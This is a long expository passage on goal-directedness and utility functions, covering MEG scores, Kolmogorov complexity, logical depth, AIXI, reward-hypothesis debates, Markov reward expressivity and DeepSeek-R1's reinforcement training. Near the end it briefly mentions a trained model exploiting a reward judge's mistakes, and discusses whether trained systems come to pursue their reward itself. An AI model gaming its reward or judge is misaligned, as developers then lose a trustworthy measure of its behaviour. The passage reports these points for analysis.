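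"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a simulated agent crossing a 4-by-10 grid to a goal square, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As more random moves were mixed into the agent's policy, its MEG score fell towards zero, whether it was scored against the reward built into the grid or against the best-fitting function that a small neural network could find.

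Then they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score against the true reward fell because an agent could now succeed more easily by luck. The best-fitting score stayed high because an agent heading for the nearest goal squares looked as if it wanted those squares in particular. An agent can evidently look very goal-directed even when its behaviour suggests a narrower goal than the one it was pursuing.

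In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that such scores can be objective. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour then look identical, and Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we set up the problem. MEG seems to handle this case well enough. If every move has the same utility, the only model available is the coin toss, and every mouse scores zero.

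Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same moves. A second mouse racing for the cheese adds another difficulty, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A mouse may also score low because it has a poor sense of smell, not because it lacks interest in the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard describe other researchers' partial remedy for this last problem, which is to test what a system can do first and then see how much of that ability it uses for the goal.

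They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the score is still informative because a model can fit badly. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour in altered environments with an analysis of its internal representations.

### How simple is simple enough?

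A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several ways to define a reasonable utility function and finds a problem with each. Allowing only functions of low complexity seems to exclude human values, which are complicated. Allowing only functions of states also excludes them, since people would prevent past suffering if they could. And a function that a human can understand might still be very alien, such as one an AI had extrapolated from the values of octopuses.

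The first of these problems is less serious if "simple" means simple compared with the behaviour. A table of someone's responses to every possible sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would need more than 10⁹⁰ rows. A description of human values could fill a library and still be far shorter than that. It isn't obvious, though, whether it would be shorter than the shortest list of habits, rules and reflexes that would predict the person equally well.

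If the utility function can be as complicated as we like, the proof refutes the claim that coherent utility functions can't drive complex, intelligent behaviour. The proof doesn't settle whether a simple utility function can do so, but sceptics who deny it need to show that a short goal can't call for complicated behaviour.

People who expect advanced AI to be coherent also have to choose between two claims. The first is that the AI will maximise some utility function. This is true even of the twitching creature, so it doesn't help us predict what the AI will do. The second is that we can use a short utility function and a planner to predict what the AI will do in unfamiliar situations. This could turn out to be false, and the axioms alone give no reason to believe it.

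## Can a simple goal require complicated behaviour?

In a comment on chaosmage's post, Oscar Cunningham describes a shopper with a simple utility function, √apples + √oranges. When offered ten free pieces of fruit, the shopper takes five of each. But the function doesn't contain the instruction "take five of each", and in other circumstances the same shopper would choose a different combination.

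If the shopper already has four apples at home, the best choice is three apples and seven oranges, which makes seven of each. If apples cost $1, oranges cost $2 and the shopper has $12, the best basket is eight apples and two oranges, with a utility of 4.24. Six apples and three oranges would give 4.18, and ten apples and one orange would give 4.16. Only the circumstances differ between the three baskets, but someone who saw only the baskets might think the shopper's tastes had shifted from one fruit to the other and back.

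If the fruit is spread over twenty stalls with different prices and closing times, the utility function is still one line, but the shopper also has to choose a route, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to visit all twenty. So a simple goal can require more complicated behaviour in a more complicated world. How complicated the behaviour is depends on whether we measure how long the description of the best policy is or how much work it takes to find that policy.

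### How long is the best policy?

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string exactly and then stops. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the languages. A string of a million zeros has a very low *K*, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a million bits.

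Suppose an agent has finitely many actions and observations and plans for *T* steps. If a computer can exactly calculate the agent's utility function *u* and the probabilities of its environment *μ*, a short program can find an optimal policy by working backwards from step *T*.

1. List every possible history of *T* steps and calculate its utility.
2. Go back one step. For each shorter history and each available action, average the utilities over the observations that might follow. Keep the action with the highest average, and break ties alphabetically.
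3. Treat that highest average as the value of the shorter history, and repeat until you reach the start.

The program needs descriptions of *u*, *μ* and *T*, plus these instructions, so the policy π* that it finds satisfies

*K*(π*) ≤ *K*(*u*) + *K*(*μ*) + *K*(*T*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the instructions and is the same for every goal. If the goal takes 1,000 bits, the environment 10,000, and the horizon and instructions another 2,000, some optimal policy has a description of at most 13,000 bits, which is less than two kilobytes. Written out as a table of responses, the same policy could be far too long to store anywhere. (Other optimal policies may have much longer descriptions, especially if the agent is indifferent between many histories.)

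The sceptics have a point if "complex" means "long to describe", because a simple goal in a simple world then never requires complex behaviour. But by this definition, an agent that followed a huge table of random moves would be more complex than a perfect chess player, and nobody would call it more intelligent. The physicist Charles Bennett makes the same objection to Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of organisation in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), because it gives a high score to coin tosses.

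The short description also leaves out an enormous amount of computation. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4ᵀ histories to evaluate over *T* steps, which is about a million for ten steps and more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 300.

### Logical depth

Bennett prefers to measure an object's logical depth, which is the amount of computation needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. A program can therefore produce a deep object quickly only if it already contains part of the answer.

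A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program contains the list and just prints it. An optimal policy can be deep, since its shortest description may be "search for the best way to achieve this goal in this world", and that search takes a very long time.

Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried the computation out. The rules of a game and the goal of winning it are ambitious in this sense. He also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. So if the goal and the world are shallow but the best policy is deep, finding that policy requires a long computation, whether through planning, training or evolution.

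Some goals require only a simple policy, even when the number of possibilities is huge. Fraenkel (2006) gives the example of nim, in which players take turns to remove objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but a child could learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. You write the heap sizes in binary and leave your opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. For example, from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), you take two objects from the first heap, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

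Chess probably has no such trick. Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the rules fit on a postcard. A postcard might hold 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits. The Lomonosov tables, which give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, take up 140 terabytes in one format, or more than 10¹⁵ bits. Regan thinks the tables may be the deepest message anyone has computed. The longest forced mate he reports from them takes 545 moves.

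Even a chess ending with only four pieces surprised experts. Chess players were once certain that a player defending with a king and rook against a king and queen had to keep the rook close to the king. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson tabulated this ending and found that the rook could often move away from its king, attack the enemy king from the side, and survive for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the table's defence within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed at first, but after studying the ending at length he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

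Thompson gave his program the rules and the aim of holding out as long as possible, with no built-in preference for adventurous rook moves. It found the unfamiliar defence by exhaustive search. This is fairly direct evidence that a dull goal need not lead to dull behaviour. It doesn't prove that the tables are deep, since nobody has ruled out an undiscovered shortcut for ordinary chess.

For larger boards, *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* cites a 1981 proof by Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein that chess on an *n*-by-*n* board is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a program can determine who wins from any position in exponential time, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into such a position. No program can therefore solve *n*-by-*n* chess in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For comparison, when *n* goes from 20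 to 40, *n*³ rises from 8,000 to 64,000, while 2^*n* rises from about a million to about a trillion.

Regan explains a related result that bears on the sceptics' argument. For any program that runs in a limited amount of memory, you can construct a chess position, on a board moderately larger than that amount, that the player to move can win if and only if the program finishes with the answer you want. Finding the winning strategy therefore also solves the problem the program was written for. Depending on the position, a player who only wants to checkmate the king may have to plan a delivery route or solve a logic puzzle, even though the goal is the same each time and its definition includes nothing about routes or logic.

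These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board. The ordinary 8-by-8 game has a finite number of positions, so in principle a player could play it perfectly just by looking up each move in a giant table. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* says that the large-board result gives some reason to think the ordinary game is hard too, but in a less well-defined sense.

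### Acting without seeing everything

Most agents have only partial information about their situation, unlike chess players, who can see the whole board. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, compares the two situations for an agent that moves between states, with some randomness, and receives rewards or penalties. If the agent always knows its state, a computer can find an optimal policy in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the agent has only partial information and plans for a limited number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but complexity theorists think it very unlikely that any fast method solves them all.

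Partial information makes planning harder because the best action can depend on every clue the agent has seen so far. Twenty yes-or-no clues have more than a million possible sequences, and the agent may need to do something different after each sequence.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even if the designers could compute for as long as they liked beforehand, they most likely could not give the agent a compact set of instructions that was quick to follow and always produced the best action. The 13,000-bit policy described earlier is compact only because it repeats the whole search every time the agent acts. Real agents therefore have to settle for less than the best policy in many situations, and the choice of motives may matter for them in a way it doesn't for an ideal planner.

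Partial information also gives an agent with a simple goal a reason to investigate. Suppose a prize that adds 1 to the agent's utility is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one of them. If it guesses, it can expect 0.5. If it first looks through a window to see where the prize is, which lowers its utility by 0.1, it can expect 0.9. The agent therefore looks, even though its utility function gives looking no value of its own. Replying to chaosmage, Cunningham makes the point more generally, saying that in some mathematical results utility maximisers tend to explore their options first, then exploit what they have found once they know enough. From outside, the exploration might look like curiosity or even play.

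### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, describes an ant crossing a beach. It turns aside for a steep dune, goes round a pebble, and stops to exchange information with another ant. Its path would look irregular and hard to describe. But the ant has only a general sense of where home is and deals with obstacles as it meets them, so most of the complexity comes from the beach. Simon thought the complexity of people's behaviour also came largely from their environment.

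The beach corresponds to the term *K*(*μ*) in the inequality above. With a map of the beach and a few rules about ants, you could redraw the ant's path fairly well, although no particular pebble appears in the rules or the goal. On a smooth tabletop, the same ant would walk in nearly a straight line.

A complicated path isn't enough for intelligence, since a marble rolling down the same beach would also take one. An ant that goes round each obstacle as it reaches it may get trapped between two rocks, where a planner would have seen the problem and taken the longer way. So Simon's example explains how a simple creature's behaviour can take a long time to describe, but not the planner's detour, which requires computation.

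The example does support the insufficiency claim, that a coherent utility function contributes little to intelligence. "Get home" is by far the shortest part of any explanation of what the ant does. In chess, too, the goal of winning can be stated in a few words, while the search for moves takes nearly all the computation. But a short goal can still make a great deal of difference, because it determines which of many possible long computations is relevant. An ant that wanted to reach the sea would take a very different path across the same beach, and a chess player who wanted to get checkmated would need different moves in most positions.

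### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Unlike the planner in the inequality, which starts with a correct description of its environment, AIXI has to work out what its environment is like. It chooses each action in three steps, summarised here from *Quantum AIXI* (2025).

1. Treat every computable environment ν as a hypothesis, with a starting weight proportional to 2^(−*K*(ν)), so that simpler environments count for more.
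2. After each observation, multiply each environment's weight by the probability it gave to that observation.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, averaged over all the environments by weight, on the assumption that every later choice will follow the same rule.

If *h* is the history so far, its value *V*(*h*) is

*V*(*h*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) · [*r* + γ·*V*(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

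The sum covers every possible next observation *e*. *P* is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, *r* is the reward that comes with *e*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

AIXI's beliefs change easily, but its goal of maximising the discounted total of its rewards stays the same. For example, an environment that takes 20 bits to describe starts with eight times the weight of one that takes 23 bits. If the first gave a probability of 0.1 to each of the next two observations and the second gave 0.9, the second ends up with about ten times the weight of the first.

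That total is a utility function over histories that can be written in one line, but the reward can encode almost any task. The same agent would try to win at chess if it were rewarded for wins, or to prove theorems if it were rewarded for proofs. The agent doesn't need a reward channel, either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and proves that an optimal policy still exists.

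According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Other agents can still get more reward in some environments. Universal intelligence is defined as that same average, so AIXI gets the top score. Sceptics could fairly object that this settles the question by choosing the definition. Still, an agent that could learn how a wide range of unfamiliar environments work, and change its methods when its predictions failed, would also be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

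Nobody can build AIXI, because *K* is not computable and so the weights aren't either. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits running for up to *t* steps, but it needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps per decision. Even with a limit of 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ × *t* steps.

The other problem is that the starting weights depend on a choice of programming language, and a bad choice can make an agent mediocre even if it is perfectly coherent and has unlimited computing power. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy forever, as long as that policy does tolerably well. This can happen if the agent starts out giving a very high weight to a world in which any departure from the policy ends all rewards permanently. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never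 finds out that it was wrong.

A coherent goal therefore doesn't guarantee intelligent behaviour, even with unlimited computing power. The impossibility claim is much stronger, because it holds that no coherent goal can produce such behaviour. The agent in this example fails because of its beliefs, and different starting weights would let it explore with the same utility function.

### Can a fixed program produce anything new?

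*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed architecture is not enough for open-ended intelligence, however much computing power it has, and that an open-ended mind must be able to change its own purposes as well as its concepts.

Part of their case is that performance on any one fixed purpose must eventually level off. This follows from their assumptions that more experience never makes an ideal learner worse and that performance has an upper limit. A purpose determines which signals an agent treats as relevant, and to make further progress, they say, the agent has to adopt a new purpose or stop rejecting an old one.

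But an agent can still have more to do when its score levels off. Suppose a mathematician's utility is 1 − 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of different theorems they have proved. After ten theorems the score is above 0.999, and it can never reach 1, but each new theorem still raises it. A mathematician with no other wants would therefore keep looking for proofs and invent whatever new concepts the proofs required. A broad goal can also make almost any subject relevant. For example, someone who wants to end malaria has reason to learn about mosquitoes, drainage and tax law.

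Their theorem is about information rather than purposes. It concerns the series of formal systems, each with its own language and axioms, that a mind adopts as it develops. Hegelich and colleagues assume that each new system adds at least *c* bits that no program could have computed from the earlier ones. After *n* steps, a description of the whole series must then take at least *cn* bits. But if the mind is a closed machine with a fixed rule and a fixed starting state, anyone can reproduce the series by copying the machine and running it for the right number of steps. Both things can be true only if

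*cn* ≤ *K*(machine) + 2·log₂ *n* + a constant

The left side grows in proportion to *n* and the right side grows far more slowly, so the inequality eventually fails. If a machine takes a million bits to describe and the series gains one bit per step, the inequality fails soon after the millionth step, when 2·log₂ *n* is only about 40. A closed machine of this kind therefore cannot keep producing new information indefinitely.

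The proof works, and it uses the same idea as the limit on the length of the best policy. Hegelich and colleagues limit what they conclude from it, accepting that a short, fixed program can generate endless complexity. One of their examples, from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a short program that runs every possible program, and so eventually prints every finite series of systems that any program could produce. They answer that this program doesn't choose between the series, and that picking out one with the required novelty would take bits the program lacks.

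They conclude that the mind's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the information it receives from outside has to change over time. Changes to the language or the rules don't help if the machine's original program makes them, because anyone could reproduce the result by running that program. To escape the limit, a machine needs something its program doesn't determine, such as input from outside or genuine randomness.

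The theorem limits every fixed program that is cut off from new input, whether or not its goals are coherent. The proof doesn't use a utility function, so it also applies to a mind with a dozen conflicting drives whose strengths change with its mood, provided that a fixed program governs the moods and nothing comes in from outside. Under those conditions, Loosemore's swarm of weak constraints would face the same limit as a paperclip maximiser. A utility maximiser with a camera, however, receives new input. The fruit shopper who reads the new prices each morning takes in information that was in neither the shopper's head nor the utility function, and can keep doing so as long as the prices change unpredictably.

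Hegelich and colleagues do apply the theorem to every individual agent, because every physical agent has limited memory, energy and time. But a finite agent isn't necessarily closed, and they recognise this when they suggest that an agent can keep gaining information from agents with different purposes. They also suggest giving a group of agents a shared external memory of unlimited size. This removes the limit on how many states the group can be in, but it doesn't create new information by itself. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, already has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on, and the theorem's proof applies to it unchanged.

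Their own design also has a fixed part, a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones level off. This directive looks a lot like a permanent goal, and the theorem allows a utility function to reward the same thing.

New information in this sense may also not matter much for intelligence. Browne already knew the rules of chess, and Thompson's table follows from those rules, so by Kolmogorov's measure the table gave him almost no new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes this sort of result to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. It proposes measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out anything that such an observer can't distinguish from random noise. By this measure, computation can create information. Grandmasters could go on learning for a very long time from a closed machine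 that only worked out the consequences of the rules of chess, as they have already learned from programs trained only by playing against themselves.

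## Has training on a single number produced intelligent behaviour?

Nobody can build AIXI, but engineers often train systems to raise a single number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that this could be sufficient for intelligence. They hypothesised that perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence all serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

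"Reward is enough" uses as its main example a squirrel whose only reward is for keeping its hunger low. To stay fed through the winter, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones and handle them on branches, leaves or soil, in wind or snow. It also has to choose hiding places, remember them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. It isn't rewarded directly for memory or deception, but without them it would probably go hungry in late winter.

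Most other rewards would demand much the same abilities. A squirrel that maximised its lifespan or its number of offspring would still need to see, climb and remember. Silver and colleagues therefore expect intelligence to emerge under many different rewards if the environment is rich enough. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might first learn to recognise pebbles, then study the tides, and eventually found a corporation to collect pebbles.

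So far this resembles the fruit shopper with twenty stalls, whose one-line goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will in practice acquire these abilities. They don't say how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. Their conjecture is about simple rewards that don't specify the abilities, rather than rewards like the 1-or-0 function, which restate the desired behaviour.

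TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". *Reward is not enough* (2022) similarly argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain what we observe and is unhelpful as a framework. These objections have some merit, because after an ability has appeared it is usually easy to think of a reward that it served. But researchers can test the conjecture about learning by training a system on a simple reward and seeing which abilities it acquires.

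### Does intelligence need several rewards?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximising reward could produce intelligence, but deny that the reward can always be a single number (a scalar). They prefer a vector, a list of separate numbers for, say, food, safety and company.

They concede that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, though separate rewards might make these more efficient. They also concede basic language, since reward-maximising agents have developed simple languages of their own. They consider four other abilities multi-objective:

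- Perception: checking for a predator costs time and energy, while not checking risks a mistake. The right balance between these costs may change over time.
- Social intelligence: partners with different needs have to find a compromise that keeps them all cooperating.
- The full range of human language: a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing their trust for next year.
- Generalisation to new tasks: an agent that has only ever seen one total has no basis for adapting when the total starts to measure something else.

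The first three are trade-offs, which a single utility function can handle. A lie that destroys someone's trust also lowers the liar's later rewards, so a far-sighted agent with one reward has a reason to be honest. The point about new tasks is stronger, because adding rewards loses information. A reward of 10 could mean 7 for food and 3 for safety, or the reverse. An agent that had tracked the two separately could adapt at once if safety became more important. But an agent with a single reward can also record food and danger among its observations, so the point mainly concerns how efficiently it learns.

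Vamplew and colleagues also point out a limit on adding objectives with fixed weights. Suppose a courier can take a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a safe route that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a compromise that scores 4 for each. With a weight of *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on safety, the compromise always scores 4. The other two score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), and one of these is always at least 5. So no weights make the courier take the compromise, even though it may be the only sensible route.

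The fruit shopper's formula, √speed + √safety, does select the compromise route, scoring it 4 and each extreme route about 3.16. The formula still produces a single number, so the limit applies to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general. No ordinary utility function can represent a strict priority like the rescue service's, because such a priority violates the continuity axiom.

Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an artificial agent trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal rewards, including some for exploring, but they think it is more practical for designers to build these in. They warn, too, that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser.

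The dispute continues. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees that a single number can't match the complexity of the human reward system, but adds that other kinds of reward are hard to design.

### A task that no simple reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

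Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Imagine a night guard who walks back and forth between a west room and an east room, and in each room either rings a bell or flashes a lamp. The owner wants a different signal from each room and doesn't mind which room gets which. Let the rewards be

*a* stands for the bell in the west, *b* for the lamp in the west, *c* for the bell in the east, and *d* for the lamp in the east.

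The acceptable patrols earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round. The unacceptable ones, with the same signal in both rooms, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. But

(*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)

If each acceptable patrol earns 10, the two unacceptable ones earn 20 in total, so at least one unacceptable patrol earns 10 or more. The owner therefore can't choose rewards that make both acceptable patrols earn more than both unacceptable ones. Making later rewards count for less doesn't help, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor.

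Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward for both, so a designer may need to know in advance where the agent will work.

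The owner can still solve the problem by paying the guard for each signal that differs from the one before. This reward is a single number, but calculating it requires remembering the previous signal. If the state includes that signal, the reward is Markov again.

### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start with preferences over histories and lotteries between histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function *u*, and a designer can turn it into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, whatever that step adds:

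reward for a step = *u*(history including the step) − *u*(history before the step)

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The fruit shopper, for example, would get 1 for the first apple and √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for the second. Every coherent agent therefore has a single reward function that fits its preferences, provided the reward can depend on the past.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step *t* in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, whatever the two futures are. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* such that

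*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)·*u*(*h*)

for every step *t* and history *h*. The guard's employer violates the fifth axiom. After a bell in the west, the owner prefers a lamp in the east, but after a lamp in the west, the owner prefers a bell. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference or erase it, but can't reverse it. Even the fruit shopper violates the axiom. An apple and an orange are equally good to start with, but after one apple, an orange is better. So a perfectly coherent agent may have no Markov reward unless the state includes a record of what it already has.

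Other goals conflict with the original four axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 8 with a safety score of −1, so the firm chooses A. The firm then learns that whichever plan it chooses, there is an even chance that the taxi will spend the day in the depot, earning 0 with a safety score of 2. Plan A now averages 2.5 in earnings and 1 in safety, and plan B averages 4 and 0.5. Both plans meet the safety limit, so the firm switches to B, which violates independence.

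Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and cite a proof that Markov rewards made of several numbers can express more goals than those made of one. They note that these additional goals always break at least one of the five axioms. Advocates of several rewards would therefore have to show that breaking an axiom is useful, or that adding a separate number is simpler than improving the memory. The taxi firm isn't a very good argument for breaking independence, since its passengers might object to a rule that lets idle days make up for dangerous ones.

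### From Go to competition mathematics

Even if a goal can be expressed as a reward, a system may not be able to learn from it. Silver and colleagues' best evidence in 2021 that such learning can work was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. Earlier researchers had divided the board game Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By playing against itself, it discovered new openings, used surprising shapes and learned to play safe when ahead. The same algorithm learned different skills for chess and shogi.

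This counts against the insufficiency claim, because the reward determined which skills the program acquired. But AlphaZero's designers also gave it the rules and a procedure for searching ahead, and great skill at a board game isn't the same as being able to succeed at many unfamiliar tasks.

Language models come much closer to that. In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers can then give it problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of training became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

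*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure version of this kind of training. To make R1-Zero, the company took a pretrained model and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Each training step went roughly as follows.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
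2. A program compared the final answers with the known solutions, or ran the code on test cases. It gave each response a reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, and added the two.
3. For each answer, the training algorithm subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers to that question and divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they varied.
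4. It adjusted the model to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are equally good or bad, the model learns nothing from that question.

After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when it answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors. The model also began writing much longer answers, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.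 Training didn't directly reward checking or reconsidering, but the model learned to do both more often because they led to correct answers.

R1-Zero was less impressive elsewhere. It mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning and wasn't much good at general writing. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers and more training, with a reward of the form

reward = reasoning + general quality + language consistency

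where the general part covered helpfulness and harmlessness. The score on one test of chat quality rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1, and on a test of following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3, while the mathematics score hardly changed, at 79.8. Some of this improvement came from the examples rather than the reward. The language component made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

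The designers had several objectives, as Vamplew and colleagues would expect, but they added them into a single number and the training still worked. That number was only as reliable as the measures that went into it. The company used another model to judge helpfulness, and applied that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes if this goes on longer.

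### How much comes from human text?

Before its training on a single number, R1-Zero was already a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this material included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. It also included some answers written by OpenAI's models.

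A network with no pretraining would produce symbols at random, so it would hardly ever receive the reward and would have almost nothing to learn from. With the training method's 16 attempts per question, a model that gets 15.6 per cent of questions right has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, if the questions are equally hard. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would get a correct answer for only about one question in 60,000.

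Researchers still disagree about how much the reward adds. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes what reinforcement learning contributes as "a few decisions the base model would not make". The paper cites earlier findings that pretrained models can already backtrack and check their work, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. Another study it cites recovered much of the gain in one model family, Qwen3, without further training, by starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright".

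*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps that it can then combine. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 0.6 per cent of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the rate for the whole problem rises to about 60 per cent. You could call this a new ability or an improvement in ten old ones, but the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

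Pretraining also uses a single number, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, so the whole process consists of training on one number and then on another. But the people who wrote the text had many different motives, and a sceptic could say that the model owes much of its flexibility to them. R1-Zero doesn't refute this, because it started from a model pretrained on human writing. AlphaZero learned without records of human games, but only in games with simple rules and a clear result. The evidence so far shows that a reward can direct and greatly improve general skills that a system has partly acquired elsewhere, but not that a simple reward could produce such skills from nothing in a reasonable amount of time.

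### Does the system want the reward?

A reward affects only what it measures. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewarding the final answer does not constrain the written reasoning, which may not have produced the answer and may not give a reader enough to reach it. Rewarding the answer does not constrain motives either, since two models with different goals can give the same correct answers.

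AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reinforcement learning generally doesn't make a system want its reward. In one example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising trash and carrying it to the bin. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button. If a robot that cares about tidying later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it care about button-pressing instead.

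Turner's test for whether an agent primarily wants reward is to offer it a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. He argues that training an agent to get a lot of reward need not make it want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that wants red objects does just as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

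The essay mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead to maximise predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, which does plan this way, would maximise its reward. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Critics also argue that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns to plan, and that the planner inside it may aim at reward. These replies show that a system could come to pursue its reward, but not that every successful system must.

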